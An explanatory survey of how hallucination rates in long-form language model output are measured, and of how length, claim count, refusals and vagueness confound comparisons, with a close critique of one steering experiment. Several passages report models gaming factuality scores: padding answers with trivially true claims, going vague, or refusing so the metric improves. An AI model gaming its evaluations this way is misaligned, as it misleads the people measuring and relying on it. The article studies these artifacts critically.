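# Length, claim count and informativeness as confounds in comparisons of hallucination rates

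## What an unsupported fraction measures and how saying less can lower it

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or has no basis in any source. Short answers are easy to score because the model either gets the answer right, gets it wrong or declines to give one. Long answers, such as biographies or encyclopedia entries, tend to mix true statements with false ones, so researchers break them into small claims, check each claim against evidence, and report the share that the evidence doesn't support. Papers and product announcements usually call this share the hallucination rate, but "unsupported fraction" is more exact.

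Developers use the unsupported fraction to rank models. Researchers use it to test methods for reducing hallucination, by comparing a model that uses the method with the same model without it (the control). A lower fraction looks better in both cases. It can result from fewer mistakes, but also from the model writing less, leaving out the claims it was most likely to get wrong, or replacing precise statements with vague ones.

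That makes length, number of claims and amount of information possible confounds. A confound is a difference between the two sides of a comparison, other than the one under study, that could produce the result by itself. If one school enters every pupil for an exam and its neighbour enters only the strongest third, the neighbour's higher pass rate is poor evidence of better teaching, because the choice of pupils could explain the whole difference. Comparisons of hallucination rates have the same problem when one model makes easier claims than another.

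### From a response to a rate

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. They asked three commercial systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Scoring a biography took four steps:

1. Extract the claims. Human annotators split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.
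2. Find evidence, which in this study meant English Wikipedia.
3. Label each claim. Other annotators marked it as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Dividing supported claims by total claims gave a factual precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. The unsupported fractions were therefore 57.5%, 41.7% and 28.5%. Irrelevant claims stayed in the total, so they counted against the system that made them.

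Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and Min and colleagues built an automatic version in which language models extract and label the claims. Most work on long-form factuality still follows the same steps, as *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes, but models now do nearly all of the work and web search has largely replaced Wikipedia. The verifier is the model or person that labels the claims.

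There was good reason to move to web search, because FActScore compares each claim with one Wikipedia page. It counts a true statement about who directed a film as unsupported if the page about the actor doesn't mention the director. For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people checked 786 claims using the whole internet. FActScore's labels agreed with theirs on 70% of the claims. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, agreed on 84%, and the paper's own tool, which tries Wikipedia first and Google second, agreed on 89%.

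Claim extraction has changed too. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE split a remark about one museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", and counted each one in the total. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It is still in regular use, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used it to score five training methods, checking each claim against ten search results. Others build their own pipeline, as Chakrabarti (2026) did in *Reliability Scales Inversely* by having a Claude model with web search extract and label the claims.

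None of these tools measures falsehood directly. Under VeriScore's rules, at least, a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators label 300 claims independently. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The score also depends on the evidence used. When they checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that answer at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. Two runs of the claim extractor on the same response produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

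### Pooling claims and averaging responses

For one response with S supported and U unsupported claims, the arithmetic is short:

unsupported fraction = U / (S + U)

factual precision = S / (S + U) = 1 − unsupported fraction

There are two ways to compute the unsupported fraction for a whole test set. Suppose a model writes one response of 40 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and another of 10 claims, 1 of them unsupported. Pooling all the claims gives 21 out of 50, or 42%. Averaging the rates for the two responses, 50% and 10%, gives 30%. The results differ because pooling gives every claim equal weight, so longer responses count for more, while averaging gives every response equal weight, so a claim in the short response counts four times as much as a claim in the long one.

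If we delete claims from the long response at random until 10 are left, 5 of them unsupported, the average is still 30%, but the pooled rate drops from 42% to 30%. Neither response has become more accurate. The pooled rate fell only because the error-prone response now makes up less of the pool. Anyone comparing pooled rates for two models of different verbosity therefore needs to know which of their responses got shorter.

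FActScore's formula averages per-response scores, as does *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, loosely describes the score as supported claims divided by all generated claims, which read literally is a pooled rate. Choosing between averaging and pooling can change a result by several percentage points. In Amatya and colleagues' test, the untrained base model produced an average of 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12.0 were supported. Pooling these claims gives an unsupported fraction of 56.5%. The published per-response average corresponds to 64.9%, though some of the gap may come from their rule for responses that contain no claims.

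### Empty responses, refusals and undecided claims

The unsupported fraction of a response with no claims is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Evaluators therefore have to choose how to handle these responses. Min and colleagues excluded responses in which the model declined to answer (abstentions) before averaging. Amatya and colleagues gave every response without claims a precision of zero, equivalent to an unsupported fraction of 100%.

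The rule for scoring responses without claims can decide the result. FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, trains on short questions, and the resulting model answered requests for long text with little more than a word. Its average precision on a set of general fact-seeking instructions was 10.1%. Leaving out the responses without claims raised the average to 78.1%, though the model's output was the same.

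Inconclusive claims, for which the verifier finds too little evidence either way, matter at least as much because they are so common. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the checkers found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", which here gives an unsupported fraction of 45%. Without the inconclusive claims, the fraction would be 9 out of 185, or about 5%.

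For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample. For the subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. They also report a precision of 97.1%, which leaves out the unverifiable claims. The model's hallucination rate could therefore be reported as 3% or 32%, depending on whether unverifiable claims are left out or counted as hallucinations.

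Practice in 2026 is split on how to treat undecided claims. Chakrabarti drops them. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has separate labels for irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims, and counts only claims labelled "supported" as supported. Dropping undecided claims is defensible because a gap in the evidence is not an error by the model, but it lets a model lower its rate by writing things nobody can check.

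### Ten claims and five ways to change them

An invented example makes it easier to see what each kind of change does to the rate. Suppose a model writes this biography of a made-up scientist, and the verifier finds the four marked claims unsupported:

1. Ilse Varga was a hydrologist.
2. She was Hungarian.
3. She was born in 1931. (unsupported)
4. Her birthplace was Szeged.
5. She studied at the University of Vienna. (unsupported)
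6. She worked on the flooding of the river Tisza.
7. She wrote a textbook on river flow.
8. The textbook appeared in 1968. (unsupported)
9. She taught in Budapest.
10. She won a national science prize in 1980. (unsupported)

The initial rate is four out of ten, or 40%. The table gives the rate after each of five changes and how many of the six correct claims remain.

| Version of the biography | Claims judged | Unsupported | Rate | Correct claims kept |
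|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 40% | 6 |
| Random deletion of five claims (expected values) | 5 | 2 | 40% | 3 |
| Selective omission of five doubtful claims | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Substitution of two claims | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6 |
| Two claims made too vague to decide | 8 | 2 | 25% | 6 |

**Random deletion.** Deleting five of the ten claims at random leaves an average of two unsupported claims among the remaining five, so the expected rate is still 40%. The rate for a single biography can differ, since 6 of the 252 ways to keep five claims leave no unsupported claims and 6 leave all four, but these differences average out over many biographies. Having fewer claims therefore doesn't by itself change the expected rate. Cutting off the end of a text can lower it, because errors tend to be more common there. Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-4o's precision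 at 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500.

Brevity does lower the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim, which is easy to confuse with the unsupported fraction. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) counts a whole answer as a failure if any of its claims is contradicted or lacks evidence. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of failing, an answer of ten claims fails 40% of the time and an answer of five claims 23% of the time, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

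**Selective omission.** Suppose the model instead drops the five claims for which its confidence is lowest, and that its confidence is an informative but imperfect guide to correctness. It drops three wrong claims (the birth year, Vienna and the prize) and two correct ones (Szeged and the teaching post), leaving the textbook's date as the only error. This version is exactly as long as the randomly shortened one but has half the unsupported fraction.

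Something close to this happened in an experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward that it earned only if a verifier found no contradiction between the whole response and a set of retrieved documents. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. Random deletion down to 13.6 claims would have left about 4.0 correct ones. So the model was not merely writing less; its shorter biographies had lost mostly wrong claims. (The averages can't settle whether the 8.6 correct claims are the same ones as before.)

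The published rate for these biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, a relative reduction of 40%. The rate calculated by pooling the average claim counts fell from 71% to 37%, a relative reduction of 48%. The difference could arise if the published rates were averaged by response.

**Abstention on hard prompts.** Refusing a hard prompt can lower a model's average unsupported fraction if the evaluator leaves refusals out. Suppose the model writes the Varga biography, with 40% of its claims unsupported, and a biography of a very famous person, with 10% unsupported. The average is 25%. If the model declines to write about Varga and the refusal is left out, the average drops to 10%, although the text about the famous person is the same as before. An evaluator who scores the refusal as 100% unsupported would report 55% for the same behaviour.

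Declining prompts lowers a model's unsupported fraction if the model declines those it would answer least accurately, and such prompts are easy to find. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, against 0.5% for InstructGPT, and Min and colleagues suspected that this had helped its score.

In short question answering, error rates are often calculated over all questions asked, so abstaining lowers them even when the model abstains at random. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of them and answered 26% wrong and 22% right. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and answered 75% wrong and 24% right. If o4-mini had skipped 52% of the questions at random, its error rate would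 have fallen to about 36% with no better judgment about what it knew. But its share of right answers would also have halved. Since gpt-5-thinking-mini still got 22% right, it must have been more accurate on the questions it attempted.

**Substitution** keeps the biography at ten claims but replaces two unsupported ones. "She was born in 1931" becomes "she was born in the twentieth century", and the claim about the prize becomes "Budapest is the capital of Hungary". The verifier finds support for both new claims, so the unsupported fraction halves. The six correct claims remain, but the two new ones tell the reader almost nothing about Ilse Varga.

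Chen and colleagues saw both forms of substitution when they used VeriScore as the training reward. Some outputs padded the answer with true but irrelevant claims, and others made statements so general that they could hardly be wrong. Padding also occurs without such a reward. In Amatya and colleagues' test, every method that answered at length produced supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. Filtering them out lowered precision on the biographies by 4 to 7 points. That is probably an upper bound on the effect of padding, since the filter also removed many claims that the human annotators considered relevant.

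**Vagueness.** In the last version, "she studied at the University of Vienna" becomes "she spent some time studying elsewhere", and the claim about the prize becomes "colleagues valued her work". No source confirms or refutes either statement. If the evaluator drops undecided claims, two of the remaining eight are unsupported, a rate of 25%. If undecided claims count as unsupported, the rate returns to 40%. Song and colleagues encountered such claims in their human study. One mentioned a systematic review on nicotine without identifying it, so the checkers could not confirm or refute the claim. If a sentence is vague enough, an extractor built to skip uncheckable content may not pass it to the verifier at all.

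Vagueness and substitution can look alike in the text, but checking the claims against the evidence distinguishes them. A substituted claim is supported and adds to the numerator of precision, while a claim that the evidence can't decide is dropped from the denominator.

### Comparing two models or methods

An unsupported fraction of 40% correctly describes the Varga biography, and 20% correctly describes each version that has it. These figures become a problem mainly when someone compares them and credits the difference to a better model or a successful method.

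In Amatya and colleagues' results on biographies, FAITH had the highest precision of all the methods, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. But it produced only 0.4 supported claims per response, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. Readers would probably not consider FAITH's biographies better, and Amatya and colleagues call the precision gain an artifact.

Product data are less clear-cut. OpenAI charted the factual accuracy of the GPT-5 generation on ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled. GPT-4o got 12.9% of its claims wrong, and gpt-5-main got 9.6% wrong. Correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. If those percentages pool all claims, the average response went from about 7.8 claims, 1.0 of them wrong, to about 6.5 claims, 0.6 of them wrong. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have left roughly 0.84 wrong claims and a rate of 12.9%. On this reckoning,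 shorter answers explain some of the drop in the number of errors but none of the drop in the rate. Better knowledge, better use of search or a more cautious choice of what to mention could explain the lower rate, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

A confound can also hide a difference between models. Min and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, had nearly equal precision at the same size, but Vicuna's biographies averaged up to 51 claims and Alpaca's about 17. If extra claims tend to be harder to get right, Vicuna did better by matching Alpaca's precision with up to three times as many claims, but the hallucination rate does not reflect this. FActScore does not measure coverage, the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the response includes. Later work such as *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures it separately.

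Whether a change counts as a confound depends on the conclusion being drawn. Selective omission is not a confound if the conclusion is that readers will see fewer false statements, because omission is how the method achieves that. But if the conclusion is that the model has become more accurate about the same set of facts, selective omission is a rival explanation that the comparison has to rule out.

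## The view that steady length, claim count and diversity show a real reduction

If a method lowers the unsupported fraction while its responses stay as long, contain as many claims and vary as much in wording, then writing less seems a poor explanation for the drop. Chakrabarti makes this argument in a paragraph headed "No length, claim-count, or informativeness confound" and supports it with figures for each of the six models in the experiment.

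### Steering a small model with a larger one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution over the possible next tokens. Chakrabarti thinks that many hallucinations begin when the model happens to draw a token that leads to a false statement. The model then continues as if that statement were true and writes more false statements that fit it.

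The experiment tests this idea by running a larger model of the same family, the oracle, alongside the model that writes. Qwen3-32B accompanies Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B accompanies OLMo-3-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B accompanies Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. For each candidate token x, the gap between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M(x) is the probability that the writing model gives the token and p_O(x) is the oracle's probability for it. The gap is positive for tokens that the writing model overrates by the oracle's standard and negative for tokens that it underrates. The average gap μ, weighted by the writing model's own probabilities, shows how far apart the models are overall, and the variance of the gap shows how unevenly they disagree. Chakrabarti calls this variance "risk" and reduces it by drawing the next token from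 a modified distribution:

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The squared term lowers the probability of tokens whose gap is far from the average, and λ sets how strongly. The term with ν keeps the average gap at μ. In the best setting for each model, the target was to halve the variance.

In a made-up example, a response has reached "She was born in" and has three possible continuations. The writing model gives "Hungary" 50%, "1931" 30% and "1929" 20%, while the oracle gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Halving the variance changes the writing model's probabilities to about 78%, 19% and 3%. The date that the oracle doubts becomes less likely, as intended, but so does the date that it prefers. Chakrabarti chose this symmetry deliberately, because boosting only the oracle's favourites would amount to leaking its answers to the smaller model. "Hungary", on which the two models already agreed,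 now has most of the probability. The response would still contain a claim of about the same length about her birth, but the claim would probably not give a year.

Steering starts only when the writing model gives the oracle's top token far less probability than usual (a shortfall two standard deviations above that model's mean). It then applies to two tokens, beginning at that point or one or two tokens later. On average, it applied to between 16 and 48 of the roughly 256 tokens in a response. The control is the same model answering the same prompt with the same random numbers but no steering, so the two responses are identical until steering first changes a token and can differ in any way after that.

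The prompts come from LongFact++, a collection of questions about general topics, famous people, citations and court cases introduced in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025). The published unsupported fractions cover only the part of the response after the steering point, so they exclude the opening that both versions share.

### What changed and what stayed the same

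All six models had a lower unsupported fraction with steering, with relative reductions of 35% to 74%. For each model, the 95% interval around the paired difference between control and steered responses excluded zero. The table lists the rates and the descriptive figures, with control values first, steered values second and relative changes in brackets.

| Model | Responses per condition | Unsupported fraction | Tokens | Claims | Self-BLEU |
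|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86 | 54.4% → 21.6% (−60%) | 254 → 253 | 6.69 → 6.17 (−8%) | 0.103 → 0.098 (−5%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 45.7% → 11.9% (−74%) | 256 → 255 | 8.30 → 7.91 (−5%) | 0.138 → 0.139 (+1%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 22 | 60.6% → 39.4% (−35%) | 256 → 256 | 7.68 → 7.32 (−5%) | 0.097 → 0.091 (−6%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 37.4% → 21.9% (−41%) | 256 → 256 | 8.52 → 8.19 (−4%) | 0.118 → 0.108 (−8%) |
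| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 34.6% → 12.8% (−63%) | 256 → 256 | 8.48 → 7.65 (−10%) | 0.144 → 0.151 (+5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 21.9% → 8.8% (−60%) | 256 → 256 | 8.25 → 8.60 (+4%) | 0.106 → 0.127 (+20%) |

Token counts differed by at most 0.5%, and claim counts changed by between −9.7% and +4.2%. Self-BLEU, which rises when responses share more wording, went up in three models and down in three, averaging a 1.0% increase. Chakrabarti infers that changes this small cannot produce a drop of 35–74%, and concludes that the steered models make fewer unsupported claims in "fixed, equally informative output".

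The inference has considerable merit, because a table like this one would immediately show the shortened biographies from Chen and colleagues' model or the near-empty answers that FAITH gave in Amatya and colleagues' test.

If a response makes about as many claims as before and fewer of them are unsupported, it must contain more supported claims, which omission alone can't produce. Multiplying the published figures suggests that Qwen3-8B went from about 5.5 supported claims per response to about 6.7, and that every model gained at least a fifth. These estimates are rough, because the claim counts cover whole responses and the rates don't. Chen and colleagues' model made no such gain. In Chakrabarti's experiment, new supported claims seem to have replaced unsupported ones. Even if every claim that Qwen3-8B lost had been unsupported, the loss would explain only part of the drop in its hallucination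 rate.

Some outside evidence also suggests that the number of claims has little effect on the rate per claim. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, splits responses from the model Kimi K3 into four groups by claim count. The share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, but the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. If the same holds for biographies and encyclopedic answers, a change of a few percent in the number of claims shouldn't matter much by itself. But the analysis compares answers to different questions, so it can't show what happens when a method changes which claims a model makes in answer to the same question.

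Two other features of the experiment support the view that the reduction is real. The first is that Chakrabarti also tried settings meant to increase the variance. In the three Qwen3 models and OLMo-3-7B, these settings made little difference to the rate or raised it, so merely disturbing the text at the same points isn't enough to lower it. The two Llama models don't offer this comparison because a software limit turned the intended increase into a decrease. Their unsupported fractions fell by about 21 and 26 points as a result.

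The control responses also seem no worse than usual for most of the models. If they had been unusually bad, any fresh attempt would have looked like an improvement. Unsteered Qwen3-8B had an unsupported fraction of 35.0% across the full set of LongFact++ prompts and a control rate of 34.6% in the experiment. Four other models also had control rates slightly or clearly below their ordinary rates. The exception is OLMo-3-7B, which had a control rate of 60.6% against an ordinary 41.3%, so some of its reduction may be a return to normal.

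### Why the checks deserve credit

Chakrabarti published descriptive figures as well as the reduction, so readers can look for an obvious artifact in each model separately. The figures cover the exact settings that produced the headline result.

Such checks are needed because a summary score can improve when a model simply answers less. Amatya and colleagues evaluated the released version of KnowRL, a method that rewards a model for declining when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Its score on the SimpleQA questions rose from 2.00 to 5.71, close to the published gain. But the model declined most of the questions, which automatically raised the score because the metric excludes refusals. Another method, FLAME, raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%, because the model declined more often. Amatya and colleagues recommend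 publishing claim counts and abstention rates with the scores. Chakrabarti's table includes the claim counts, and nearly every response ran to the length cap, so wholesale refusal is unlikely to explain the result.

A length check can also overturn a result. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), prompts that asked for concise answers appeared to make a model more faithful to the documents it had retrieved. After adjustment for the logarithm of answer length, the order reversed, and verbose answers scored 0.824, neutral ones 0.791 and concise ones 0.714. There were only 50 answers of each kind. The adjustment also depends on an assumption about how faithfulness varies with length, which is a problem when the prompts themselves determine the length. Chakrabarti's experiment avoids that assumption because the two versions of each response are about equally long.

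### What the samples and settings allow

The lengths match because generation stops at a cap of about 256 tokens. The matching lengths do rule out the possibility that steering lowered the hallucination rate by making the model stop before the cap, since that would have reduced the token count. But responses that would have run to 300 or 600 tokens are both cut off at about 256, so the table can't show whether steering would shorten a response that ran to its natural end.

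For four of the models, the claim counts are averages over only 20 to 23 responses per condition, and Chakrabarti gives no intervals for them. A standard deviation of 3 claims per response seems a reasonable guess for an average of about 8. With that value, if the 23 control and 23 steered responses of Qwen3-8B were independent, the 95% interval around the change of −10% would run from roughly −30% to +11%. The responses are paired, which could narrow the interval considerably, but the averages don't show by how much. Chakrabarti describes the shifts as indistinguishable from no intervention, but with samples this small, that is weak evidence that the true shifts are negligible.

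Claim counts also fell in five of the six models, with an average drop of about 4% across all six. This could well be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely. Still, Chakrabarti's description of the shifts as "non-directional" understates how much they lean toward fewer claims.

Counting claims over the whole response also makes any loss of claims look proportionally smaller. Each pair of responses shares its opening, so any change in the number of claims must come after the steering begins. If a quarter of Qwen3-8B's claims fell in the shared opening, its loss of 0.83 claims would be 13% of the claims that the steering could affect, compared with 10% of all its claims. The published rates cover only the part after the opening, so claim counts for that part would have matched them better.

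The average self-BLEU change of +1.0% doesn't mean that each model's wording was equally varied in both conditions. It comes from large changes that cancel out, including −8% in Qwen3-4B and +20% in Qwen3-14B. Ignoring the signs, the typical change is about 7.5%. However, even the largest shift is only 0.021 on an index from 0 to 1, and it may be noise in a set of 20 responses.

Small samples affect the main result too, since a few bad responses can contain a large share of the errors. Across the 18 configurations in *AgenticFinBench*, the worst tenth of the questions contained between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims. In a sample of 20 responses, the worst tenth is two responses. Errors are much more common in Chakrabarti's data, so they are probably less concentrated. The intervals around the reductions allow for variation between responses, but some are wide. For Qwen3-4B, the measured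 reduction of 15.8 percentage points has an interval from 2.0 to 31.3.

Those intervals don't account for the choice of setting. Chakrabarti tried four starting points and four strengths, then reported the best combination for each model after seeing the results. The earliest starting point was ineligible because no real controller could act before detecting a problem. That left six settings meant to reduce variance, and the best of six noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. If all six worked equally well and their errors were independent, the best result would overstate the true effect by about 1.27 standard errors on average. For Qwen3-4B, that is roughly 9 of the 15.8 points. The settings share prompts and a control, so the real overstatement should be smaller.

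Choosing the best-performing setting can't explain the direction of the effect, because both strengths of variance reduction lowered the rate in all six models when steering began right at the trigger. The size of the reduction, 35–74%, would probably be smaller on a fresh set of prompts. One of the percentages also depends on how it is calculated. The paired reduction for Llama-3.2-1B is 24.7 points, but its two overall rates differ by 32.8 points, perhaps because some responses had no judged claims in one of the conditions. Dividing the paired reduction by the control rate gives a 45% reduction, compared with 60% in the table.

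The experiment's reliance on an oracle is a further limitation. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling because a larger model detects the trouble spots and shapes the correction at each one. A developer who could run Qwen3-32B constantly alongside Qwen3-4B might prefer to have the larger model write the answer. This matters less for the causal question, since the experiment can still show that changing the draws at certain points changes the rate later on. Chakrabarti also verified that the average gap barely moved at the steered tokens, with a median drift of at most 10⁻¹¹ (in units of log probability). That check confirms what the steering did to the probabilities, but not whether the resulting claims were as precise as the ones they replaced. The example of "Hungary" and "1931" shows why they might not be. Obeso and colleagues end their prompts with a request for "as many specific details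 and examples as possible". If Chakrabarti kept that request, a model that replaced dates with safer statements would be failing to follow it.

### Errors by the verifier

Chakrabarti did not have people check the Claude verifier's labels. The best available evidence of its accuracy probably comes from tests of a similar system by Obeso and colleagues, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet and web search to label names, dates and other entities. One person's labels matched the system's on 84% of a sample of 50. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

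Errors like these would mostly hide a reduction. If a verifier catches 80.6% of false claims and wrongly rejects 15.8% of true ones in both conditions, a real drop of 20 points shows up as about 13. (The two verifiers can't have identical error rates, since three of the steered rates in the table are below 15.8%.) Errors that affect the two conditions differently are more worrying. If steering leads a model towards well-known facts, for example, a web search will find support for them more easily than for obscure facts that are equally true.

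Chakrabarti offers a statistical marker instead of human checks, computed from the gap between the writing model and the oracle. It distinguishes unsupported from supported tokens with a score of 0.68 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which modestly supports the labels. The marker doesn't depend on the verifier, but it relies on the same kind of disagreement with an oracle that the steering manipulates, so it can't provide a neutral check on the steered text.

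### The test between consecutive claims

In a separate experiment, Chakrabarti took control responses with two unsupported claims in a row and at least one supported claim, and steered only the tokens between the two unsupported claims. The verifier then checked the claim that came next. Chakrabarti reports that the steering prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors across seven models and two steering strengths.

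The control rate is 100% by construction, because the experiment only uses places where the second claim was unsupported. Any fresh draw would do better than that. In ordinary responses that mix supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim was followed by another 68% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B, 60% in Qwen3-4B and 50% in Qwen3-8B. Redrawing the second claim without steering might therefore appear to prevent about 32%, 40% and 50% of the errors. Steering prevented 21–28%, 50–52% and 33–39%, so only Qwen3-4B beats this rough benchmark. The benchmark may be too demanding, because the test prompts had already produced runs of errors and may be harder than average. A second control with new random numbers and no steering would show how much of the effect remains.

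Chakrabarti publishes the number of undecided claims only for this experiment, and for some models it is large. With the variance halved, Llama-3.2-3B produced 10 supported, 17 unsupported and 12 undecided claims. The published rate of 63% (17 out of 27) leaves out the undecided claims. Counting them as unsupported raises the rate to 74% (29 out of 39) and lowers the share of errors prevented from 37% to 26%. Qwen3-14B had only one undecided claim at the milder strength, and counting it as unsupported raises the rate from 40% to 44%.

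Other researchers do the opposite. Obeso and colleagues treat entities with insufficient information as hallucinated, and *AgenticFinBench* combines hallucinated and unverified claims into a single "unconfirmed" rate. The choice matters more when a method can change how easy the text is to check. If steering made wrong claims too vague to decide, as in the last version of the Varga biography, the published rate would drop while the response kept its length and possibly its number of claims. Chakrabarti doesn't report how many claims were undecided in the main experiment, so readers can't recalculate the 35–74% with those claims included.

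## The view that leaving out doubtful claims is itself the improvement

Chakrabarti's argument depends on the steered responses containing about as many claims as before. Other researchers would not require that. They argue that a model that doesn't know when Ilse Varga was born should leave the year out, and that a model that has learned to do so is better than one that guesses. On this view, the model improves by making fewer claims, so the drop in claims can't be a rival explanation for the improvement.

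### The incentive to guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different birthdays for the researcher Adam Kalai, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the persistence of such answers to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and a refusal has none, so guessing has the higher expected score, as it does on any question to which the model can think of a possibly correct answer. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, which favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues add that such grading gives no credit for answers that "omit dubious details",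 so the argument covers long answers as well as refusals.

Their remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust how readily it guesses.

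When a model works from memory, its best option for some facts is to leave them out. Kalai and colleagues study arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the share of these facts that a model gets wrong just after pretraining (the first stage, in which it learns to predict text) is at least roughly the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Teaching the model to be careful can stop it from making up a birthday it never learned, even though it can't supply the right one.

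The same scoring works for a biography if each supported claim adds one point and each unsupported claim subtracts L points. The original Varga biography has six supported claims and four unsupported ones, so it scores 6 − 4L. The version that omits five doubtful claims has four supported and one unsupported, so it scores 4 − L. The shorter version scores higher if L is more than two-thirds, meaning that an unsupported claim does more than two-thirds as much harm as a supported claim does good.

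Plain accuracy sets L, the penalty for a wrong claim, to zero, so a model never scores better by leaving out a doubtful claim. The unsupported fraction has the opposite fault, because it doesn't penalise omission. A biography containing only the supported sentence "Ilse Varga was a hydrologist" would have a rate of 0%. The incentive argument is a good reason to penalise errors, but it doesn't justify judging a model by a rate that ignores what the model left out.

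### Selective prediction

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies systems allowed to decline questions. Researchers measure the share of questions such a system answers and the error rate among those answers. A system can lower its error rate by declining the questions it is likely to get wrong, though it then answers fewer of them. Declining at random also reduces the number of answers, but on average it leaves the error rate unchanged.

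Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way for a model to decline questions, using four leading models of late 2025 and the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table gives the share of questions each model got right and wrong before and after this check, calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1. The shares are accurate to about a percentage point because those scores are rounded.

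| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

If Gemini 3 Pro had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have answered about 50% of all questions correctly and 20% incorrectly. With the check, it got 61% right and 9% wrong, so the check was picking out errors. Every model also lost some right answers to the check, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on L. For these models, the check raises the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a threshold between a quarter and a half of the value of a right answer. When the question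 stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

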